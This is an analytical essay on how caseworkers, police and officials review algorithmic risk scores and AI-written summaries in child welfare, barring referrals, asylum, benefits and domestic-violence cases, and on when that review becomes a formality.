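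Snow thinks this may have been caution rather than automation bias. The manager may have been right, since five flags could point to something she hadn't seen in person. Clearer evidence would be a practitioner closing a case against her own judgement because of a low score, but Snow found no examples. She had imagined such a case before the interviews, in Supporting Families' post *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019). A social worker has misgivings about a child's bruises but closes the report because the tool rates the child as low risk. The post recommended teaching staff about a tool's limitations so that they would not feel intimidated by it.

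Another of the invented cases suggests a recent failure can make practitioners less willing to accept a low score. The tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but the previous week someone had wrongly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious with the boy because of that mistake, despite the tool's rating.

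Five conditions seemed to influence how practitioners used a tool: how well they understood it, whether they saw value in it, whether they could suggest changes, whether its output matched their expectations, and how they viewed human judgement. Those who combined the tool with their own judgement tended to acknowledge that people have biases and overlook things. Those who ignored it tended to consider human judgement superior, and some described feeling confident in their practice. This fits the idea that confident people use tools less, but a belief about human judgement in general isn't the same as confidence in one's own. Snow also could not identify the conditions behind deference from a single case.

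The interviews may also understate how common deference is. Five of the 13 practitioners were not yet using the tool, so their answers were hypothetical. One practitioner using the American tool said that managers had told staff not to base decisions solely on it, so people there knew which answer their employer preferred. The manager's reply shows that what people say about their own habits can differ from how they respond to a case. Only two of the 13 had less than five years of experience, while eight were managers, so the sample included few of the people most likely to doubt themselves.

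To find out whether self-doubt causes over-reliance, researchers would need to ask caseworkers how sure they are before they see a score, then compare their answers with how often they are right. That comparison would be difficult because researchers lack known outcomes to check against. Caseworkers have the same difficulty judging themselves. A screener who doesn't know how her past cases turned out can't tell whether her typical error is 2 or 4.

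## How does the design of a tool limit what a reviewer can do?

When a caseworker rightly distrusts a score, the tool's design affects whether she can find the mistake. It also affects whether she can do anything about it other than reject the whole score.

The most detailed evidence comes from Allegheny County. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. They saw screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and saw two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. For a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), the same team asked 12 of these workers about possible redesigns of the tool, which the county had been using for almost five years.

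These studies are good evidence of how workers experienced the tool, but much weaker evidence that workers were right when they disagreed with it, because the researchers did not follow up on what happened to the families.

### A number without reasons

Allegheny's screen showed a number or a default label, with no explanation. Most workers knew very little about what went into the score. They remembered brief training, years earlier, on running the tool and viewing the score. The county publishes documents about the model online but deliberately told its own staff little, because the designers feared that workers who understood the model would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

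Workers tried to figure out for themselves how the tool produced its scores. Screeners informally bet on what a score would be, and their guesses were often accurate. Colleagues discussed puzzling scores across the office. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records affected the score.

They got a lot right, for example that repeated reports and younger children raise the score. They also believed that the score rose with the number of people in a report. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight in the model. (Large families could still get high scores if the screen showed the highest score of any child, as it did in the first version.) One supervisor thought that public assistance records contributed to the score, although the model had stopped using them in November 2018.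 A screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then reran the tool on a report with new allegations and saw the score go up.

Wrong theories like these can lead to bad overrides. A supervisor who discounts a score of 19 because she thinks it reflects welfare payments is correcting for something that isn't in the model. Another supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when she reran the tool, with no apparent change to the inputs. Experiences like this made some workers distrust the tool in general, which doesn't help them identify which scores are wrong.

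The county withheld information to keep workers from manipulating the score, but this doesn't seem to have fully worked. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly.

### Facts the worker cannot enter

Screeners often knew things about a family that the model could not take into account. Several described "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other during a custody dispute. Each report adds to the family's history and can push up the score, even if a screener who has spoken to the people involved thinks the children are safe. In another case, workers overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the records wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

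The missing facts could also indicate danger. Workers investigated one low-scoring report because the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. In the companion study, a screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had been treated in another county. The score was low, probably because the local databases had no record of the treatment, but the agency investigated anyway.

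Screeners could add what they knew mainly by choosing from a fixed list of allegation types, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". They couldn't enter that a father had moved out or that the caller had a grudge. A screener might therefore know that a score of 17 was too high without knowing whether it should have been 15 or 5. She could reject the score, but then she would also lose whatever it correctly reflected about the rest of the family.

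Kawakami and colleagues think these accounts support De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation of the Allegheny fault, that screeners caught bad scores by checking them against other information. The accounts show that screeners make such checks, but not how often the checks lead to the right answer, since workers are more likely to remember the overrides they feel sure about. Repeated reports raise the model's score because they tended to precede the outcomes it predicts, so a screener who attributes a series of reports to spite will sometimes be wrong.

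### A prediction about a different question

By the time of these interviews, the tool predicted only whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Screeners mostly wanted to know whether the child was in danger now. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes a similar gap in decision aids more generally, between the outcome workers care about and the substitute the tool predicts. In the companion study, all five workers asked about this agreed that they and the tool were assessing different kinds of risk.

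One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported for skipping school. The score may be high because of the family's records, but truancy alone doesn't put a teenager in great danger. The score and the supervisor's judgment could both be right, in which case she has no error to correct. She has to decide how much weight to give a two-year risk when nothing seems urgent, and the tool doesn't help her do that.

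The county deliberately chose the longer period to complement the screeners' focus on immediate safety. In 2018, a deputy director described getting screeners to trust the score as a process, but trust is only part of the problem. Some workers were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how to combine it with their own assessment. Others rejected the idea that a forecast should decide whether an investigator visits today. Better information about the model might help the first group but would probably not persuade the second. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes follow-up work in which researchers began designing training materials with the workers to address the mismatch between the score's time frame and the workers'.

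The choice of target also makes it hard to tell whether an override was a good decision. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts. If a supervisor closes a report and a court removes the child 20 months later, her override will look like a mistake, even if the reason for the removal was that the mother had died in the meantime, which nobody could have predicted from the call. One supervisor suggested counting only what happens within 90 days. That would be fairer to workers whose job is to judge immediate danger, but it would miss the slower harm that the county bought the tool to catch.

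### A threshold that becomes a default

A label like Allegheny's makes investigation the default above a certain score, so a supervisor has to justify not investigating instead of simply deciding whether to investigate. One worker said that screeners would ask whether the label required them to send on a report with no apparent safety concerns. It did not, because a supervisor could override it.

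But workers had reason to think that overriding was unwelcome. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often they overrode the label. Nobody knew of an official limit, but workers felt they had overridden too often in some months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One mentioned not wanting to be "accused of not using the tool".

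These workers followed the score because they felt pressure to, not because they trusted it, so teaching them about its weaknesses would not have changed much. The pressure may have been partly imagined. Agencies have good reasons to monitor overrides, and Kawakami and colleagues report what workers believed about the meetings rather than what managers said in them. But if workers believed their overrides were being counted, the effect on their decisions would be much the same whether or not the pressure was real.

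A default can affect decisions to which it doesn't apply. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. While they were watching, she saw a high score and switched her recommendation from closing a report to investigating it. She explained that she had to recommend an investigation, but the score was below the threshold for the label. This is a single case, but the researchers watched screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool. It also suggests that the other workers who said they ignored the score may have been mistaken.

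Investigators sometimes complained to a supervisor about reports she had sent on under this pressure. She couldn't easily explain these decisions because investigators don't see the score.

### A score that arrives before the worker has a view

A worker who sees the score first may interpret everything she reads afterwards in light of it. In Allegheny, screeners had usually collected the allegation and the family's history before they ran the tool, so they could form a view without it. Supervisors, who made the final decision, received the case report, the screener's recommendation and the score together, so they had less opportunity than screeners to form an independent opinion.

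The supervisor could also count the score twice. If the screener changed her recommendation because of a high score, as the one above did, the supervisor might treat the score and the recommendation as separate reasons to investigate, even though the score led to the recommendation. The problem would be smaller if the report also recorded what the screener planned to recommend before she ran the tool.

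It isn't clear how much the timing of the score matters. Kawakami and colleagues did not compare different timings, and the Colorado counties that showed teams the score at different points also differed in other ways. Seeing the score late also does little to keep an undecided reviewer from relying on it too much. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor said she ran it on an "iffy" report and felt certain about an investigation once she saw a high number. A screener said she usually followed the tool more when she was in a hurry.

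### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Workers had to write down their reasons for closing a report that Allegheny's tool had labeled high-risk. The designers wanted this extra effort to make workers reflect and to help identify scores that might be wrong. Workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. They rarely got a useful reply. When managers did respond, they tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped giving feedback. Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

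The UK Home Office's immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one. It applies a set of rules to migrants' records and recommends what officials should consider next. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, documents the campaign group obtained through freedom-of-information requests show that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. Privacy International worries that officials with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations without examining them.

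The Home Office defended the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection and freedom of information regulator, during a dispute over how much the department had to disclose. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system.

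The last point means that officials can't start enforcement against someone with a single click. Accepting a recommendation may even create more work overall than rejecting it. But when officials make the choice, only rejection requires an explanation, and the department's reply doesn't contradict this. Privacy International gives no figures on how often officials reject recommendations, or how often they are right to. The documents are therefore good evidence of an unequal design, but not of its effect on decisions.

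The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which cases to prioritise, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted the department's account and allowed it to keep the remaining passages secret. But the ICO was deciding whether releasing them would help people evade immigration controls, so its decision doesn't settle whether officials review recommendations properly. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, challenges how the Home Office processes personal data in IPIC and another tool.

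### What Allegheny's workers wanted instead

For the companion study, the researchers prepared ten ideas for changing the tool and discussed them with workers, though not every worker saw every idea. The table shows how many workers thought each of five ideas would be at least somewhat helpful.

| Idea | Found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove facts and people, then recalculate the score | 8 of 8 |
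| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Show workers how their own past decisions turned out | 4 of 6 |

The most popular idea would let reviewers change what the tool considers and see how the score changes, so they wouldn't have to accept or reject the whole score. One supervisor wanted to see what would happen if the tool disregarded a father's jail term from ten years ago. Two screeners worried at first that they might not know enough to make such changes or might introduce bias, but both became interested once they saw a sketch.

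Workers also wanted more detail than a list of factors. One screener said that knowing a report was the mother's fourth would not help unless she could see what the earlier ones were about, since they might all concern the same incident. Several were less interested in a range around the score. Some said they would just look at the peak, and one expected the range to confuse her. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual or had missing information, which would give them something to check.

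People disagreed about whether a tool should show similar past cases. Some hoped these would make decisions more consistent, while one supervisor objected that a neighbour's case had nothing to do with the family in front of her. Screeners in the Colorado county studied in *Sibyl* had also worried that relying on similar cases could lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The *Sibyl* researchers left the feature out of their decision tool, although officials thought it might help them investigate odd predictions afterwards.

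Feedback on past decisions is appealing because screeners rarely learn what happened to a family. But two workers feared that managers would use the feedback to monitor them, which is understandable after the meetings about overrides.

These opinions help identify what frustrates workers, but they don't show that any of the changes would improve decisions. Workers who can edit the inputs may remove a fact that matters. Kawakami and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on badly wrong outputs.

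### The case for making overrides harder

Some of the workers' suggestions would not have made disagreement easier. A supervisor proposed that anyone who adjusted a score should have to write down why, and two screeners suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score. They wanted more control over the tool but also thought people should have to answer for how they used it.

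Research on judges offers some support for restricting overrides. Since 2011, Kentucky's default has been to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money for bail, and judges who depart from it have to give a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. If judges hadn't had to give a reason, they might have made more decisions like these.

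But the judges made these overrides even though they had to give a reason, so the study is better evidence that discretion can be prejudiced than that a small obstacle prevents its use. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the Kentucky law changed judges' decisions at first, but that the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Requiring a reason that takes only a few words to write may not deter overrides for long.

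In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of judges did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked. A rule that made every override difficult would restrain the other judges but would also hinder this 10%.

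How much this matters depends on who is overriding the tool. In the earlier example, Office A's workers mostly corrected the tool's errors, while Office B's mostly replaced its right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a new form discourages workers from making half of their overrides, good and bad alike.

| | Accuracy without the form | Accuracy with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 95.0% | 92.5% |
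| Office B | 85.2% | 87.6% |

The form helps an office if its judgement is poor but harms it if its judgement is good, and an agency can't tell which is the case from its override rate alone.

Requiring a written reason for an override may deter bad overrides more than good ones. A screener who knows that the father is in jail can say so in one sentence, whereas someone with a vague dislike of the score may struggle to justify overriding it. But a prejudiced official can learn which phrases supervisors accept, and a tired one may not bother to write down a good reason, so overrides also depend partly on who has time to fill in the form.

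The court results may also apply less well to child protection. Bail algorithms typically predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which is close to what the judge has to decide. Allegheny's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but a supervisor might close a report because the child is safe now. Judged by later removals, she could look as bad as the judges in the 90% even if she was right that the child was safe at the time.

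## What changes when the tool summarises the file or drafts the decision?

A caseworker who sees a risk score still has the evidence to compare it with. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call and could open the family's records, which probably helped them disregard scores that were too low. A summary replaces some of that evidence. Someone who reads only the summary can tell whether it makes sense, but not what it leaves out.

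A text tool can add something false or leave out something important. A reviewer can check a false statement against its source. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, about legal AI, that she can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. Suppose a file takes 60 minutes to read and its summary takes 5. A caseworker who reads only the summary saves 55 minutes but cannot find an omission. Reading both lets her find it but takes 65 minutes, unless the summary helps her read the file faster.

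### A referral with one fact missing

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers refer staff who may have harmed someone, and a caseworker reads the evidence and decides what to do next. In October 2026 the service published a transparency record for a tool that summarises this evidence. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. When a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, she finds a summary attached, with a source document cited for each point. The service stresses that caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

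In a hypothetical referral, a care home has dismissed an assistant after staff found a resident with a bruised wrist. The file is 60 pages long.

| Document | Relevant content | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Referral form | The resident had a bruised wrist, and the assistant was on duty | Yes |
| Assistant's statement | She caught the resident during a fall | Yes |
| Colleague's statement | He heard a shout and saw her helping the resident up | Yes |
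| Personnel record | No disciplinary action in six years | Yes |
| Minutes of a staffing meeting, page 47 | In March, another resident's daughter complained that the assistant had gripped her father's wrist, and the manager had "a quiet word" | No |

From the summary, this looks like an accident. The assistant has an innocent explanation, a colleague's account fits it, and her record is clean, so the caseworker closes the referral. A caseworker who also read page 47 would see two similar complaints involving two residents. The clean record would also mean much less, because the manager dealt with the first complaint informally. The caseworker would then send the referral on for a full investigation.

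Everything in the summary is true, and all four citations lead to the right documents. The caseworker could check them in a few minutes and come away more confident, but nothing would prompt her to open the minutes of a staffing meeting. In its guidance for employers, *How to make a good quality barring referral*, the service itself asks for first-hand witness accounts rather than summaries.

Automated checks wouldn't catch this either. The DBS tool checks that its statements follow from the passages it retrieved, but Illingworth points out that it doesn't check whether those were the right passages. A second AI system might not notice the gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI checkers tended to miss omissions in clinical notes, and that five kinds of fix failed to make them usable for finding omissions.

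The service lists over-reliance as a risk and plans to counter it with training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these all instruct the caseworker to rely on the tool less, which is a little unfair because other people can carry out the quality checks. But the protection against a missing page depends mostly on caseworkers reading the whole file.

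Caseworkers may well have time to read the full file. About 16 people handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four a day each, which leaves around two hours per referral if they do nothing else. That is probably enough time to read 60 pages, though not a much longer file.

The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, then about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if the testers had found no serious omission in any of the 140 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). At 1,200 referrals a month, that would be about 25 summaries with a serious omission each month.

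### Asylum summaries that specialists had already checked

The Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases from decision-makers who had the summaries with 95 from decision-makers who did not. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32%. Participants logged their own cases, and the department chose the participating units because they were available.

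Technical specialists read every summary before anyone used it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This was a sensible precaution because real asylum claims were at stake, but it meant the pilot could not show what decision-makers do with a summary the specialists would have rejected.

The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Its reviewers checked a sample and judged a similar proportion of decisions sound with and without the tool, but the department does not give the sample size. At most, the result applies to summaries that specialists had already approved.

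The evidence on over-reliance is even weaker. The department explored it in 11 interviews, and none of the interviewees felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People can be wrong about this. One Allegheny screener, for example, said the score had never changed her recommendation, and then changed a recommendation because of it.

In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said the lack of references limited the time they saved. A companion tool for finding country policy did give references, and it saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

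The summary tool came into use on 27 April 2026. In the Home Office's parliamentary answer *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The department was still setting out its arrangements for ongoing evaluation and feedback. If the live tool is as error-prone as the pilot version and specialists no longer screen its output, about one in eleven summaries will be faulty when they reach a decision-maker.

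Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, stresses that both tools create new text for the decision-maker to consider instead of just organising the original sources.

### Notes of a meeting the worker attended

AI-written meeting notes are easier to check, at least at first, because the social worker was at the meeting. She may remember that the mother mentioned a new partner, and notice if he is missing from the notes. Inspectors of children's homes in England are in a similar position. Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)* drafts three sections of an inspection report from written inspection evidence, and inspectors edit the draft.

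Social workers do catch serious errors. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she works, with people from 17 local authorities. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a document, while others spent hours. Social workers told the researchers about gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal ideation. These are only the errors people noticed, so we can't tell from them how many were missed. Parker thinks a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to spot than a plainly false statement.

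Managers, courts and the family's next social worker were not at the meeting, so they rely on the note as evidence of what was said. If the note falsely reports suicidal thoughts, they may have nothing to check it against, especially if the council has deleted the recording. Another tool could then repeat the error in a summary of the whole file, with a correct citation to the note.

Choosing what matters in a long file is also difficult for the software. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which case notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but complex files are the ones a caseworker would most want summarised.

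### What the published figures measure

Most figures that agencies publish measure time or satisfaction. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a tool in Swindon cut social workers' administrative time by 63%, and that the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. The shorter conversations could mean that social workers stopped pausing to type or that they learned less about the person, and the figures don't show which. *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a pilot with 20 staff said they saved around 11 hours a week.

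Saved time improves review only if workers can spend it reviewing. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the council is consulting on removing 22 full-time posts while AI takes on administrative work. Its social workers would use Beam Notes, which Fairfax County has also adopted and which could free up 20% to 30% of their time. The deputy leader says the aim is to transform services rather than remove staff. But the council also has a £98 million budget gap, and social workers can't spend the same hours checking notes and covering for colleagues who have left.

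American food-assistance agencies mainly report their tools' results in dollars. These tools look for possible mistakes in a case instead of summarising it, so they affect which parts of a file get attention. Michigan's tool runs before a worker approves a claim, and the state says the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is about $9 per review, before subtracting the cost of false flags, and officials have not disclosed how common those are.

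Nevada's tool gives possible errors a risk score so that workers can prioritise cases. SAS, the vendor, reported that the tool helped find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months, and the state says it has not led to wrongful denials or delays. States have a strong incentive to buy such tools because, under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The main error rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals, so a state could improve its rate while wrongly refusing more eligible families.

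There is even less information about veterans' claims. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that officials say AI won't replace the people who process these claims. The article also cites Representative Nikki Budzinski, who says some employees report that the technology produces incorrect information. The employees' reports could reflect a few mistakes or a serious problem.

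### A chatbot with planted errors

The best direct evidence about decisions comes from an experiment on 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. They work for nonprofit organisations and advise people on food assistance, but don't decide who gets it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had made some of them wrong.

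The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some people saw a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right for its users to do better than people working alone.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
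| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

To get the last column, let U be people's accuracy alone, C their accuracy with correct suggestions and W their accuracy with wrong ones. With a chatbot that is right in a share a of cases, they are right in a share a·C + (1 − a)·W. This is greater than U when

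a > (U − W) / (C − W)

For the easy questions, that is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or 81%. The calculation assumes that people treat suggestions the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall accuracy. This seems reasonable because Gosciak and colleagues found no significant link between a chatbot's quality and how often people agreed with it.

So even a poor chatbot would help with questions that caseworkers can't answer, but it would have to be quite good to help with the ones they can already answer. The real chatbot that inspired the study was right on 85% of the multiple-choice questions and 76% of a set of open-ended versions. It is probably more accurate on easy questions, but if it isn't, it would hardly help with them.

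Caseworkers were bad at telling a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Wrong suggestions led them to miss about half of the questions they would have answered correctly alone, and correct suggestions fixed a little over half of their wrong answers. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also relied on it too little when it was good. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%.

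The steep fall on easy questions deserves some caution. There were only four such questions, and the researchers had classified them as easy because the control group did well on them. Some of that success was presumably luck, which would make the 75% too high, though luck is unlikely to explain a fall to 30%. The researchers had also asked participants not to look anything up, and 37% failed an attention check. A caseworker with a policy manual and a real client might catch more errors, though she might also have less time to check.

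The chatbot saved almost no time, even though people didn't have to type a query. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with it and 38 without it.

These planted errors were wrong answers, not missing facts. The nearest evidence on omissions is a study by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. This counts against the idea that omissions are especially hard to notice, at least in messages to patients. It is still not reassuring about review, because the doctors missed most errors of both kinds.

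### Compared with a tired reader

Agencies can reply that people miss things too. Someone reading her third 50-page transcript of the day will overlook a sentence, and a social worker who types up a visit from memory later that day will forget part of it. Parker acknowledges that AI notes may be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better. She also reports that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. Backlogs also do harm, because people have to wait for a decision until someone reads their file.

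Suppose a caseworker reading a file without help misses a decisive fact with probability h. A summary omits that fact with probability s, and when it does, she fails to find it in the file with probability k. Assuming she notices everything in the summary, she misses the fact with probability s·k when she uses the summary, rather than h.

Suppose a caseworker misses a particular fact in 10% of cases when she reads the file without the tool, and the tool's summary omits it in 5%. If she reads only the summary, she misses the fact in 5% of cases, half her rate without the tool. If she also reads the file as carefully as before, she misses it in 10% of the cases where the summary omits it, or 0.5% of all cases. If the summary makes her skim the file and that 10% rises to 60%, she misses the fact in 3% of all cases. By this reckoning, an agency can gain even when caseworkers rely heavily on summaries,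 provided the tool misses less than they would without it.

The Home Office evaluation has no figure for h. Its 9% isn't a good estimate of s either, because it includes inaccuracies as well as omissions, and nobody reported how many would have changed a decision. Some facts, such as a remark in the minutes of an unrelated meeting, may be hard for both the reader and the tool to find. In that case k could be well above h even for a careful reader.

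An experiment with court files shows that a tool can make review faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued doesn't respond. With an AI assistant that cited the documents, they were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Few of the cases had defects, so the results are weak evidence of whether the assistant helped people find them. The reviewers also had a set list of requirements, such as the date of the last payment, so they could notice if something was missing. The caseworker in the invented referral had no such list, and no reason to look for an earlier complaint about a different resident.

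## When has human review become a formality in practice, and why?

Spain, Poland and the Netherlands each used a decision aid for years with officials formally in charge. Critics in each country later argued that the officials had offered little protection against its mistakes. Spanish police rarely changed the software's ratings, Polish clerks applied a badly designed formula, and Dutch reviewers checked claimants' paperwork without knowing why the software had selected those claimants.

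### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police decide how much protection a woman needs after she reports violence by a partner or former partner. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the version that police began using in March 2019. An officer marks each of 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Each level has its own protective measures. At the lowest, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they may guard her house, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

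The officer has much more information than the rating, since she has talked to the woman and can consult police databases, witnesses and physical evidence. She can also raise the rating, though she can't lower it. But officers left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona that Eticas cites. The figure seems to come from someone close to the system, since *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), the interior ministry's account of VioGén, lists a Jorge Zurita Bayona as a contributor.

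Eticas concludes that officers have handed the decision to the software, but an agreement rate alone can't show that. This one is especially hard to interpret because the officer fills in the form. If she thinks the man is dangerous, her answers may already have raised the rating. In other cases, she may have thought the rating was too high but had no way to lower it. The figure is also 12 years old, and the ministry has revised the form since.

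A low override rate limits how many of a tool's errors reviewers can correct. If reviewers change a share r of the tool's outputs, and the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, they can correct at most r/e of its errors. Suppose VioGén rated 20% of women too low. Officers who raised 5% of the ratings would have corrected at most a quarter of these errors, even if every change was right. If it rated only 4% too low, they could have corrected them all. The 95% acceptance rate is therefore alarming only if the ratings were often too low.

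The evidence on whether the ratings predicted killings is mixed. In 2014 the newspaper El Mundo published a leaked document about 15 women killed that year by men they had reported. Fourteen of them had a low or non-specific rating. That is about the same share as among all active cases, 94% of which were in the two lowest levels in 2015, according to figures in the Eticas audit. If the ratings had predicted killings well, fewer of the 15 should have had low ratings. But 15 is a small number, and police protection may have saved some women with high ratings.

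VioGén was better at predicting further violence in general. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by the system's own team that found an area under the curve of between 0.66 and 0.80. The area under the curve is the chance that a woman who is attacked again has a higher score than one who isn't, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

In some cases officers seem to have had good reason to raise a rating. In February 2018 a psychologist, Itziar P., gave the police recordings of her husband's death threats, and they rated the risk as low. She asked a judge to bar him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of the rating, and seven months later her husband killed both girls. In 2022 police in Madrid accepted a "low risk" rating for Lobna Hemid, who had told them her husband regularly punched and kicked her. He later killed her, according to The Star's *An algorithm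 told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

A human reviewer is supposed to take facts like these into account. But these cases came to light because they ended in deaths. There is no comparable story to report when an officer prevents an attack by raising a rating.

Officers also get very little feedback. Juan José López Ossorio, who has run VioGén since its early stages, puts the chance that a man kills a woman after she reports him at about one in 10,000. An officer who took 100 reports a year would see, on average, one such death in 100 years, so she can't learn from experience which low ratings are dangerous. Training could make up for some of this, but critics complain that few of the officers who validate the ratings have enough of it, according to AlgorithmWatch.

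### Polish clerks and a badly built formula

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Front-line staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every piece of data from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The questions sounded open, but each had a fixed list of answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

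The clerk knew the answers and the resulting profile, but the rules connecting them were secret. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that policymakers used the scientific appearance of profiling to justify this secrecy and to hide a change in people's rights. HIIG reports that the system confused both clerks and the unemployed. A clerk who thought a profile didn't suit someone would have struggled to work out which answer had caused the problem.

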